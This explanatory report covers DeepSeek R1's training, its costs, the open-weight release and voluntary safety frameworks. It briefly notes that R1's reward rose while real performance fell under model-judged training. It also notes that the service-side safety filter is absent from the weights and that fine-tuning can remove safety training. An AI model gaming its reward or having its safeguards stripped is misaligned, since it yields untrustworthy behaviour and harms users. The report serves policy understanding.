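# Cheaper reasoning models, open weights and the pace of AI safety practice

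## Reasoning models, open weights and safety frameworks

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in a long written chain of steps before it answers. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released one called R1 for anyone to download. DeepSeek (2025) said it performed "on par with OpenAI-o1", a reasoning model that OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, offered only through controlled access. DeepSeek reported that training cost about $6 million, including the base model, while outside estimates for rival models were in the tens of millions. The US stock market fell sharply that month. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that by September 2025 users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, making it the most popular model of its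 kind there.

Calling R1 "on par" with o1 is fair for mathematics but too generous for some other areas. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two models on many tests. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, and o1 scored 79.2%. o1 was slightly ahead in competitive programming, more clearly ahead on graduate-level science questions (75.7% against 71.5%) and far ahead on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts (47.0% against 30.1%). The researchers took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China. R1 therefore came close to the frontier, the highest capability reached by any publicly known model at a given date, and it came closest on problems with checkable answers.

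DeepSeek was also not among the developers that had promised, eight months earlier, to publish rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Its cheap and capable model was now on thousands of other people's computers.

### Making a reasoning model

Training begins with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The training program shows the model a passage, compares its guess at the next token (a word or part of a word) with the actual token, and adjusts the model's weights to improve the guess. The weights are the numbers that determine what the model produces. DeepSeek pretrained a model with 671 billion weights on 14.8 trillion tokens. This produced a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which can continue almost any text but has had no training as an assistant.

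Post-training is everything a developer does to a base model after pretraining. The most important part for reasoning is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems and an automatic check rewards it for correct answers.

A model might be asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and six numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. The checking program compares the model's final answer, which has to be in a fixed format, with the reference answer, 47. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0, including the 53 that results from leaving out the subtraction. The program doesn't check the steps, so an attempt that reaches 47 through two mistakes that cancel out also scores 1.

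DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization, turns these ones and zeros into a training signal by comparing attempts with one another. It samples 16 attempts at each problem and gives each attempt a score:

score = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts reach 47. Leaving aside a second reward for correct layout, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program then adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring attempts more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. The useful problems are therefore those the model already solves some of the time.

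DeepSeek first applied this method to the base model with no worked examples, and called the result R1-Zero. Over the training run, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to go back over earlier steps. The word "wait" was almost absent at first and became common only after step 8,000 of 10,400. This behaviour probably drew on what the model had learned in pretraining. The pretraining text held a great deal of mathematics and code, and the researchers suggest that this let the base model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. If so, the cheap reinforcement learning stage depends heavily on the expensive pretraining before it.

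The method also depends on having a reliable way to check answers. DeepSeek tested computer code by running it, but left mathematical proofs out of the training problems because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. Essays have no comparable test, so DeepSeek used a second model to judge them. It found that with too much of this training, R1's reward kept rising while its real performance fell.

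R1-Zero reasoned well but was unpleasant to use because it switched between English and Chinese mid-answer. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it in a longer series of stages. It first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, then used reinforcement learning on checkable problems. It then trained the model on about 800,000 further examples, roughly a quarter of them unrelated to reasoning, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. To score harmlessness, the researchers trained a separate model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. They used the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards only in the final 400 of the last round's 1,700 steps. By then the model had already gained nearly all of its final ability in mathematics and programming, and the safety training changed how it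 responded without removing that ability.

### What a downloaded copy allows

Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's or a partner's servers. The developer can screen requests, refuse some, ban accounts, or change or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained weights of an open-weight model, although its data and code may stay private.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on a private machine where nobody else sees the requests. They can keep that version permanently, whatever the developer later decides. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose, and share the altered copy. They can examine the numbers inside the model as it runs, which is valuable to researchers who study how models produce their answers. Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning, but on their own servers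 and under their own rules.

Hardware limits this freedom somewhat, because the full R1 needs a server with several expensive chips. But DeepSeek also released six smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The smallest has 1.5 billion weights and can run on an ordinary laptop.

DeepSeek's website and app run R1 with a safety system that is not included in the downloadable weights. A program compares each user's message with a list of risky keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation and a set of safety rules to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and the service can then retract the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, R1 scored 89.3% for safety with the system and 35.0% without it. That drop overstates the danger, because R1 did worst on copyright requests such as reproducing song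 lyrics, and the average across six safety tests fell only from 95.0% to 85.9%. DeepSeek recommended that anyone offering R1 as a service build a similar system, but a person running a private copy can ignore that advice.

Safety training stays in a model's weights when someone else obtains them, but the new holder can train it away. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged this in the peer-reviewed version of their paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), writing that a public model is "vulnerable to further fine-tuning that could compromise inherent safety protections".

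The same access also brings benefits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits open-weight models with decentralizing power and making safety research possible, but warns that users can trivially disable external safeguards such as content filters. Both effects arise because the developer no longer controls how people use the model, so a developer probably can't publish weights and get these benefits without the risk.

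Developers often call such models "open source", and DeepSeek called R1 "fully open-source". Its licence lets anyone sell products built on R1 or use its outputs to train other models. But the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more than weights in its definition of open-source AI. A developer must also publish the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. DeepSeek did not publish R1's training data, so by that standard R1 is only an open-weight model. The looser usage persists, and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) says that "open source" mostly means open weights when people apply it to AI models.

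An outsider can use a model's weights to change what it does, but not to find out what went into it. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, gave this limit as a reason for caution in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*: "We might not know what's in there."

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model much larger than R1. Three days later it had to stop taking new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity, but it still published the weights ten days after the unveiling. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that developers anywhere may download, run and adapt the model. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing the weights makes commercial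 sense for a company short of chips, since other firms then run the model on their own hardware and spread it further than Moonshot could. Such a company therefore has a reason to publish soon after training ends.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which tests and safeguards a dangerous capability requires before training or release can continue. The developer identifies a capability that could do severe harm, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It tests its models against that threshold during development and states which safeguards it will add if a model crosses it. If no safeguard is good enough, the developer is supposed to stop. Several companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier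 AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities.

The idea became something like an industry norm on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among them, along with Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, and to say at what point a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risk below that point. The French summit opened on 10 February 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek released R1.

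These promises are voluntary, and some companies did not keep them on time. At one point METR counted twelve companies with a published policy, when the number that had made the promises had grown from sixteen to twenty. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in 2024 but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

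The wording also fits closed models better than open ones. The full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), mentions model weights twice, both times as something unreleased that a company should protect from theft. It has no provision for a company that intends to release its weights, even though some signatories were already doing so. Meta praised its own Llama 3 in its statement on the day, and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi used its statement to repeat a commitment to open-source its language models. The commitments also cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read strictly, that excludes a model that only matches the best models of a year earlier, even if those earlier capabilities were what made safeguards necessary.

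A framework of this kind is a developer's promise about its own models. It can prevent harm only if the organizations able to build a dangerous model have made the promise, and only while they keep some control over the model once people are using it. Falling costs undermine the first condition because more organizations can build such models, and some of the new ones have promised nothing. Publishing a model's weights undermines the second because people whom no developer can monitor or cut off can then use the model. Both changes happen regardless of how far safety work has progressed. Training gets cheaper whenever engineers find a better method, and companies can post weights before anyone has finished testing the model or prepared for its misuse.

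How serious this is depends on three things that can be measured at least roughly: how far the cost has actually fallen, how long a dangerous capability is limited to closed models before it appears in one that anyone can download, and how much of a model's safety training remains after someone tries to remove it. A long interval between closed and downloadable models would give defenders time to fix vulnerable software or tighten the screening of DNA orders, and open models might help them do it. If the interval is short, even a leading laboratory that follows its framework exactly may only postpone for a few months the misuse it set out to prevent.

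## What a training-cost figure includes

DeepSeek's figure of about $6 million for R1 is an estimate of the cost of renting chips for the final training runs. It leaves out the experiments, staff and equipment that made those runs possible. Part of the argument over the figure arose because people compared it with figures for other companies that included far more expenses.

### From arithmetic to dollars

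Analysts usually work out the cost of a training run with this formula:

cost = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and total FLOP is the usual measure of how much computing a run used. The peak is the chip's theoretical maximum rate. Utilisation is the share of that peak spent on useful work, which is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours, so the bracket gives the useful work one chip does in an hour. Dividing total FLOP by the bracket gives chip-hours, and multiplying those by the price per chip-hour gives the cost in dollars.

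The dollar figure is sensitive to the last two inputs, utilisation and the price per chip-hour. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Across these ranges, the same amount of computing can cost nearly five times as much at one extreme as at the other.

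Developers seldom publish total FLOP, but anyone who knows the size of the model and of its training data can estimate it:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* counts six operations per parameter (model weight) for each training token: two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Only active parameters, the ones used for a given token, count. DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1, is a mixture-of-experts model, so it has many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, so counting all 671 billion would overstate the computation by a factor of about eighteen.

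### DeepSeek-V3: $5.576 million

With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the estimate for V3 is:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek based its training-cost figure on its own count of chip-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle and 5,000 for post-training, for a total of 2.788 million hours, all on Nvidia's H800 chip. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour and arrived at $5.576 million.

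Running the formula in reverse also checks whether the hours are plausible. An H800 has a peak of about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 2.788 million hours at full speed would yield 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V3 needed about a third of that, which implies a utilisation near the top of Denain and Wu's range but not unusual.

DeepSeek's engineers later published their own measurements in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). They report a utilisation of 39% or 44%, depending on how they count the computation for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the text. The rule of six leaves out attention and gives 222 billion FLOP per token for V3, while the paper puts the actual figure at about 250 billion. With the paper's figure, the pretraining hours imply a utilisation of 39%. The paper also reports that 2,048 chips processed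 about 273 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly what DeepSeek had declared five months earlier.

All of these numbers come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows only that the account is consistent. But Epoch AI checked the declared cost against what a model of this design should need and found it "if anything high". (Epoch AI's own utilisation figure is 23%, because it used the chip's higher peak for 8-bit arithmetic, which V3 used for part of its training.) The figure for the final run is therefore probably sound, but the price per GPU-hour is less certain. At $1.50 the same run costs $4.2 million, and at $3 it costs $8.4 million. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so the $2 rate is an assumed rent rather than what it paid.

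### R1: another $294,000

DeepSeek did not say what the reasoning stage had cost until September 2025, when it added a table to the supplement of R1's peer-reviewed paper in Nature. The table, which also appears in *DeepSeek-R1*, has three entries at the same $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
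| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The chip-hours fit the description of the runs. DeepSeek used 512 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1, which makes 101,376 and 40,960 chip-hours. The total cost is 5.3% of V3's, and the two costs add up to $5.87 million.

More than two thirds of the reasoning cost went to R1-Zero, the trial model. DeepSeek rewrote R1-Zero's correct answers and used them as the first examples for R1 to learn from, but R1 did not reuse R1-Zero's weights. So the table already includes some spending that was closer to research than to a final run. A developer that had the examples could in principle have repeated the rest for about $92,000 of chip time.

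When the table came out, a Scientific American subheading put the cost of making the model at $300,000. The article itself added the roughly $6 million for the base model, V3, but the smaller number is easier to remember, and it applies only to someone who already has V3. Similarly, claims that a reasoning model costs tens or hundreds of dollars to train refer to fine-tuning a model that someone else paid to pretrain.

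Outsiders had overestimated the cost of the reasoning stage. In January 2025 Epoch AI estimated that it cost about $1 million, partly because it assumed 64 attempts at each problem, whereas DeepSeek made 16. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, suspected that DeepSeek had not disclosed how much computing it used because the amount would reveal how many chips it had. If the later table is accurate, the final runs needed 512 chips, a quarter of the cluster that had trained V3, for less than two weeks.

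### What the figures leave out

DeepSeek disclosed the largest omission in its V3 report, which says that the $5.576 million excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment trains a version of the model with one component removed or changed to find out whether that component helps, and a developer may run a great many of them before choosing a design. Patel and colleagues say that V3's memory-saving form of attention, for example, took a team several months to develop. The table also leaves out the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek mentions for R1, which used a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips.

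A figure for one successful run would also leave out any failed runs before it. DeepSeek says that V3's pretraining never had to go back to an earlier saved copy, so this run itself had little waste.

Staff and data also cost money. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek had about 150 employees in January 2025, and they repeat a claim that it offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. The $10,000 figure for creating R1's training examples covers only chip time, not the work of the human annotators who rewrote some of the model's reasoning and checked more of it.

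Rental prices are a fair basis for costing a single run, because the chips do other work afterwards, but a company that wants its own cluster has to pay for the equipment upfront. Zhao and colleagues estimate that networks like theirs cost about $4,390 per connected chip. At that rate, the switches and cables for 2,048 chips cost about $9 million, which is more than the entire published training cost and doesn't include the chips.

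Other organizations paid some of the development costs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining advances used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, and estimates the computing used to develop each one. Among the advances that took significant resources, the computing required doubled every year. A company that reads about such a method in a paper can use it without paying to develop it.

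### How much goes on research

Denain and Wu tried to estimate the hidden part of the computing cost, and could do so for three companies. MiniMax and Z.ai (the Zhipu.ai of the Seoul commitments) had to disclose their spending on research computing when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both also publish most of their models, which lets outsiders estimate the FLOP used to train each one. The third was OpenAI, for which Epoch AI already had an estimate.

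For each Chinese company, Denain and Wu compared a year of spending with the models released in the year starting one quarter later, since a developer pays for training some months before a release. They converted each model's FLOP into dollars with the formula above. Because they did not know the true utilisation or price, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

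Final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. The budgets were about $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024, $216 million for Z.ai and $141 million for MiniMax. The companies spent the rest on experiments, generating training data and models they never released.

The percentages are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo family lowers the share to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because Denain and Wu could not remove the cost of the research behind those models from the denominator. Z.ai's disclosure covers fees to outside computing providers but omits hardware the company owns, so its true share may be smaller than 12.3%. The article also gives utilisation during reinforcement learning as 5–20% in the main text but 1–10%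 in the appendix.

OpenAI's figure rests on press reports about documents that investors saw in September 2024, before the year was over. Epoch AI added $3 billion for training to $2 billion for research, a figure that assumes OpenAI was spreading a larger research bill over two years. The training cost of GPT-4.5, the largest model in the total, is also uncertain. Epoch AI based its estimate on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. Still, even at MiniMax, the share spent on final training runs would have to more than double to exceed half the budget, and the three companies differ enormously in size.

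If DeepSeek's shares were similar, its $5.87 million would imply between $26 million and $61 million of research computing. This is only a guess at the scale, since DeepSeek released other models in the same period and its real ratio is unknown.

Patel and colleagues call the $6 million figure "wrong" and compare it to presenting one part of a product's bill of materials as the price of the product. They are "confident" that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, have invested more than $500 million in chips. They estimate that the servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus another $944 million to operate. They believe the two companies have access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800.

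That is a fair description of how people used the number, but it does not contradict DeepSeek, which had said what it was leaving out. The $1.6 billion is also not the cost of V3 or R1, because the chips were also used for a trading business, for answering users' requests and for training other models. V3's final run used 2,048 of them, about 4% of the estimated total, for under two months. Patel and colleagues refer readers to their own chip-supply model for the details, so the estimate is hard to check.

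The cost of a final training run can fall while the cost of developing a model rises. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Over the same period, OpenAI's annual spending on research computing was on course to grow from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

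The relevant cost figure depends on who is paying. A leading laboratory has to discover what works, and Denain and Wu point out that a rival able to learn this from the leader could get similar results for a fraction of the cost. Such a follower should need fewer experiments, so final runs should make up a larger share of its spending. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Both followers still spent well over $100 million a year on research computing, which is a better guide than $6 million to what an organization would have to spend to keep producing competitive models.

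### Comparing like with like

Comparing V3's $5.6 million with OpenAI's $5 billion gives a ratio of about 1 to 900, but that ratio is meaningless because the first figure covers a single training run and the second covers a year of research. Prices to users are also misleading, because they include profit. When R1 came out, DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens and OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much, but Epoch AI attributed most of that difference to OpenAI's profit margin.

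Comparing the FLOP used in final training runs is better than comparing dollar costs, since FLOP counts don't depend on hardware rental prices or accounting choices. They still leave out experiments, but they do so for both models being compared. Epoch AI keeps a table of FLOP estimates and labels how confident it is in each. The table also lists scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, so readers can compare models of similar ability.

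| Model | Weights | Released | Training FLOP | Confidence | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | Open | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
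| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | Open | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 |

The closest match is between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the updated R1, which came out three months apart and had almost the same score. Claude used about eight times as much computing as the updated R1. GPT-5 used about eleven times as much computing as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly lower and came out more than five months later.

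Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used 86 times as much computing as Kimi K2.5 and scored no better. The gap between closed and open models is not usually this large. GPT-5, another closed model, beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of the computing, so Grok 4's total mainly reflects how much xAI was willing to spend. Developers outside China also do small training runs. OpenAI trained its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, with about as much computing as the Chinese developers used.

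For o1, the model R1 was meant to match, training compute can only be estimated as a range. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and that the reasoning stage added between 1% and 30% to that. On those assumptions, o1 took between 3 and 20 times as much compute as R1's base model, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Figures for the newest open-weight models have more gaps, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the inputs needed to estimate pretraining compute. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The rule of six gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the figure for V3. For V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, it gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴. On V3's chips, at V3's utilisation and price, pretraining V4-Pro would cost around $16 million, though this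 is an illustration and not a reported cost. The estimate is also less complete than the same calculation was for V3, because DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding, and then distilled them into one, which the rule of six doesn't cover.

Epoch AI's table has no FLOP estimate for Z.ai's GLM-5. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives Moonshot's Kimi K3 104 billion active parameters, based on the released files. Each trillion tokens of pretraining would therefore need about 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The total can't be calculated without a traceable token count, and any dollar figure for K3 that omits that count deserves little trust.

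The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from a project that the South Korean government supports, provides a more recent figure. A.X K2 is about the size of V3, with 33 billion active parameters, and its developers budgeted 70 days of pretraining on 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. That is 860,000 chip-hours, which would cost $5.2 million even at $6 an hour, three times the price DeepSeek assumed for its older chips. This was a budget and not a final account, but it suggests that others could do a run on the scale of V3 for about what V3 cost.

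Companies differ much more in total spending than in the cost of single training runs. OpenAI spent 23 times as much on research computing in 2024 as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax, over roughly comparable periods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the two Chinese companies combined, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before. These totals cover serving users as well as research, so they reflect the size of the companies and are a poor guide to the cost of any one model.

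For final training runs of models with similar ability, the evidence supports a cost ratio of about ten to one, though anything from three to twenty to one is compatible with it. Only the comparison with Grok 4 supports a ratio of a hundred to one. The tenfold gap partly reflects improvements in training methods rather than differences between developers, because in the closest comparisons the cheaper model came out months after the more expensive one.

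## Why the same capability becomes cheaper to train

DeepSeek trained V3 for under $6 million in chip rental, largely because each token passes through only a small part of the model and the chips did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Compressed attention memory and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation made it cheaper to turn V3 into a reasoning model. DeepSeek published these methods, and other developers have adopted and improved them.

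### Mixture-of-experts

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which relates the tokens to one another, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters. In a dense model, every token goes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that selects which experts process each token.

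V3 has 256 such experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses eight of them for each token. The router scores the experts by comparing the token's vector (the list of numbers that represents it) with a vector for each expert. The eight highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to higher scores. Eight out of 256 is about 3%, but every token also goes through the attention step and a shared expert, so each token uses 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, or 5.5%, and DeepSeek paid for the arithmetic of a 37-billion-parameter model.

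Extra experts improve a model even when the computing per token stays the same. A dense 671-billion-parameter model would probably still be better than DeepSeek's, so DeepSeek didn't get the equivalent of one for an eighteenth of the computing. Moonshot measured the benefit of extra experts while designing Kimi K2, K3's predecessor. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) reports that adding experts at a fixed number of FLOP consistently lowered the validation loss, which is the model's prediction error on text held back from training. Moonshot therefore put 384 experts in each layer of K2, still with eight active.

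The design saves arithmetic but not memory, because the chips have to hold all 671 billion parameters. The experts also sit on different chips, so the chips have to send tokens to one another. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the ratio of computation to communication at about one to one, so a simple program would leave the chips waiting about half the time. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a schedule that moves one batch of data while the chips work on another, and restricted each token to experts on at most four servers.

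A router can also send too many tokens to a few experts, leaving the other chips waiting for the ones that hold those experts. DeepSeek addressed this by adding a small bias to each expert's score. After every training step, the program lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones by a fixed amount. Earlier designs penalised the model for uneven routing, and the penalty could make its predictions worse.

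### Compressed attention memory

When a model generates text, its attention step compares the newest token with every earlier one. Each earlier token has a key, used for the comparison, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The program stores the keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

V3 has 128 attention heads, each making its own comparison using a key and a value for each token, both 128 numbers long. Storing them in full would take 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 instead shrinks the token's vector to 512 numbers, stores those with 64 more that carry its position, and reconstructs the keys and values from them when needed. Storing 576 numbers instead of 32,768 is a 57-fold reduction. Over V3's 61 layers, at two bytes per number, a 30,000-token answer takes about 2 gigabytes instead of 120, which would exceed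 the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H800 chip.

However, few competing models store separate keys and values for every attention head. Many share them across groups of heads, and Zhao and colleagues found that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model needed about seven times as much memory per token for keys and values as DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSeek credits this technique mainly with making the model cheaper to run. It also matters for training, because reinforcement learning requires running the model a great deal. For R1, DeepSeek generated 16 attempts at each problem, many of them thousands of tokens long, before each update to the weights.

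### Eight-bit arithmetic

Developers had usually trained large models with 16-bit numbers. V3's training used 8-bit numbers for most of its matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation. In theory this doubles the speed, and it also reduces the memory needed for intermediate results.

Eight bits can represent at most 256 different values. In the format DeepSeek chose, the largest is 448 and the smallest above zero is about 0.002. The program therefore rescales each group of numbers so that the largest one fits, but a single extreme value can then cause small values in its group to round to zero. If the largest number is 1,000, for example, the program multiplies the whole group by 0.448, so a value of 0.002 becomes about 0.0009 and rounds to zero. DeepSeek limited this problem by rescaling small groups separately, 128 numbers at a time for the intermediate results and 128-by-128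 blocks for the weights.

Adding up the products also causes errors. The H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision in its running totals, and in a test with sums of 4,096 products the error reached nearly 2%. To reduce this error, DeepSeek moved each partial total into a more precise 32-bit register after every 128 products. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, at higher precision. The overall speed-up must therefore have been less than twofold.

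To check the method, DeepSeek trained two smaller models in both 8-bit and 16-bit formats on about a trillion tokens. The 8-bit versions' loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit versions', a difference DeepSeek considers within the normal randomness of training.

### Reinforcement learning without a second model

Reinforcement learning rewards answers that are better than expected, so it requires a prediction of how well the model will do. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older and widely used method, a second model called the critic makes that prediction. The critic is usually about as large as the main model, and the developer has to train both together.

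Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek later used for R1. It samples a group of answers to the same problem and uses their average reward as the prediction. Each answer's score, called its advantage, is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. With four answers to an easy problem and four to a hard one, the results might be:

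| Problem | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Hard | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

The one success on the hard problem gets three times the credit of a success on the easy one. A critic would have to learn which problems are hard, whereas GRPO roughly estimates difficulty from the group of sampled answers.

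The algorithm also limits how much the model can change in response to one batch of answers. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) describes how the algorithm divides each token's new probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and caps the credit once that ratio passes a set limit. With a limit of 1.2, a token in a correct answer gets credit for rising from a probability of 0.30 to 0.36, but no additional credit for rising further.

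Dropping the critic mainly saves memory. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, counts three sets of model weights for PPO (the model in training, a fixed reference copy and the critic) and two for GRPO. But GRPO often needs many more answers per problem, because the average score of a few answers is a noisy prediction. Generating those answers offsets some of the saving, though compressed attention memory helps with this. In Shao and colleagues' own test, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. This result shows that the method works, but it doesn't measure how much computing it saved.

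The same paper has a more striking result about data. Before any reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored 36.2% on MATH, while Google's Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, had scored 33.6%. To collect training data, Shao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise mathematical web pages, used it to search a huge public archive of the web, had people label more pages from promising sites, and repeated the process until they had 120 billion tokens. When they trained small models on this collection and on existing ones, the model trained on the new collection scored 23.8% on grade-school word problems and the next best scored 14.3%. The comparison with Minerva covers only mathematics, so it doesn't show that good data can replace size in general.

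### How fast efficiency improves

The usual estimate of the overall pace comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They fitted a formula relating performance to model size, amount of data and date, using more than 200 language model results from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of text prediction. They found that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold across the interval.

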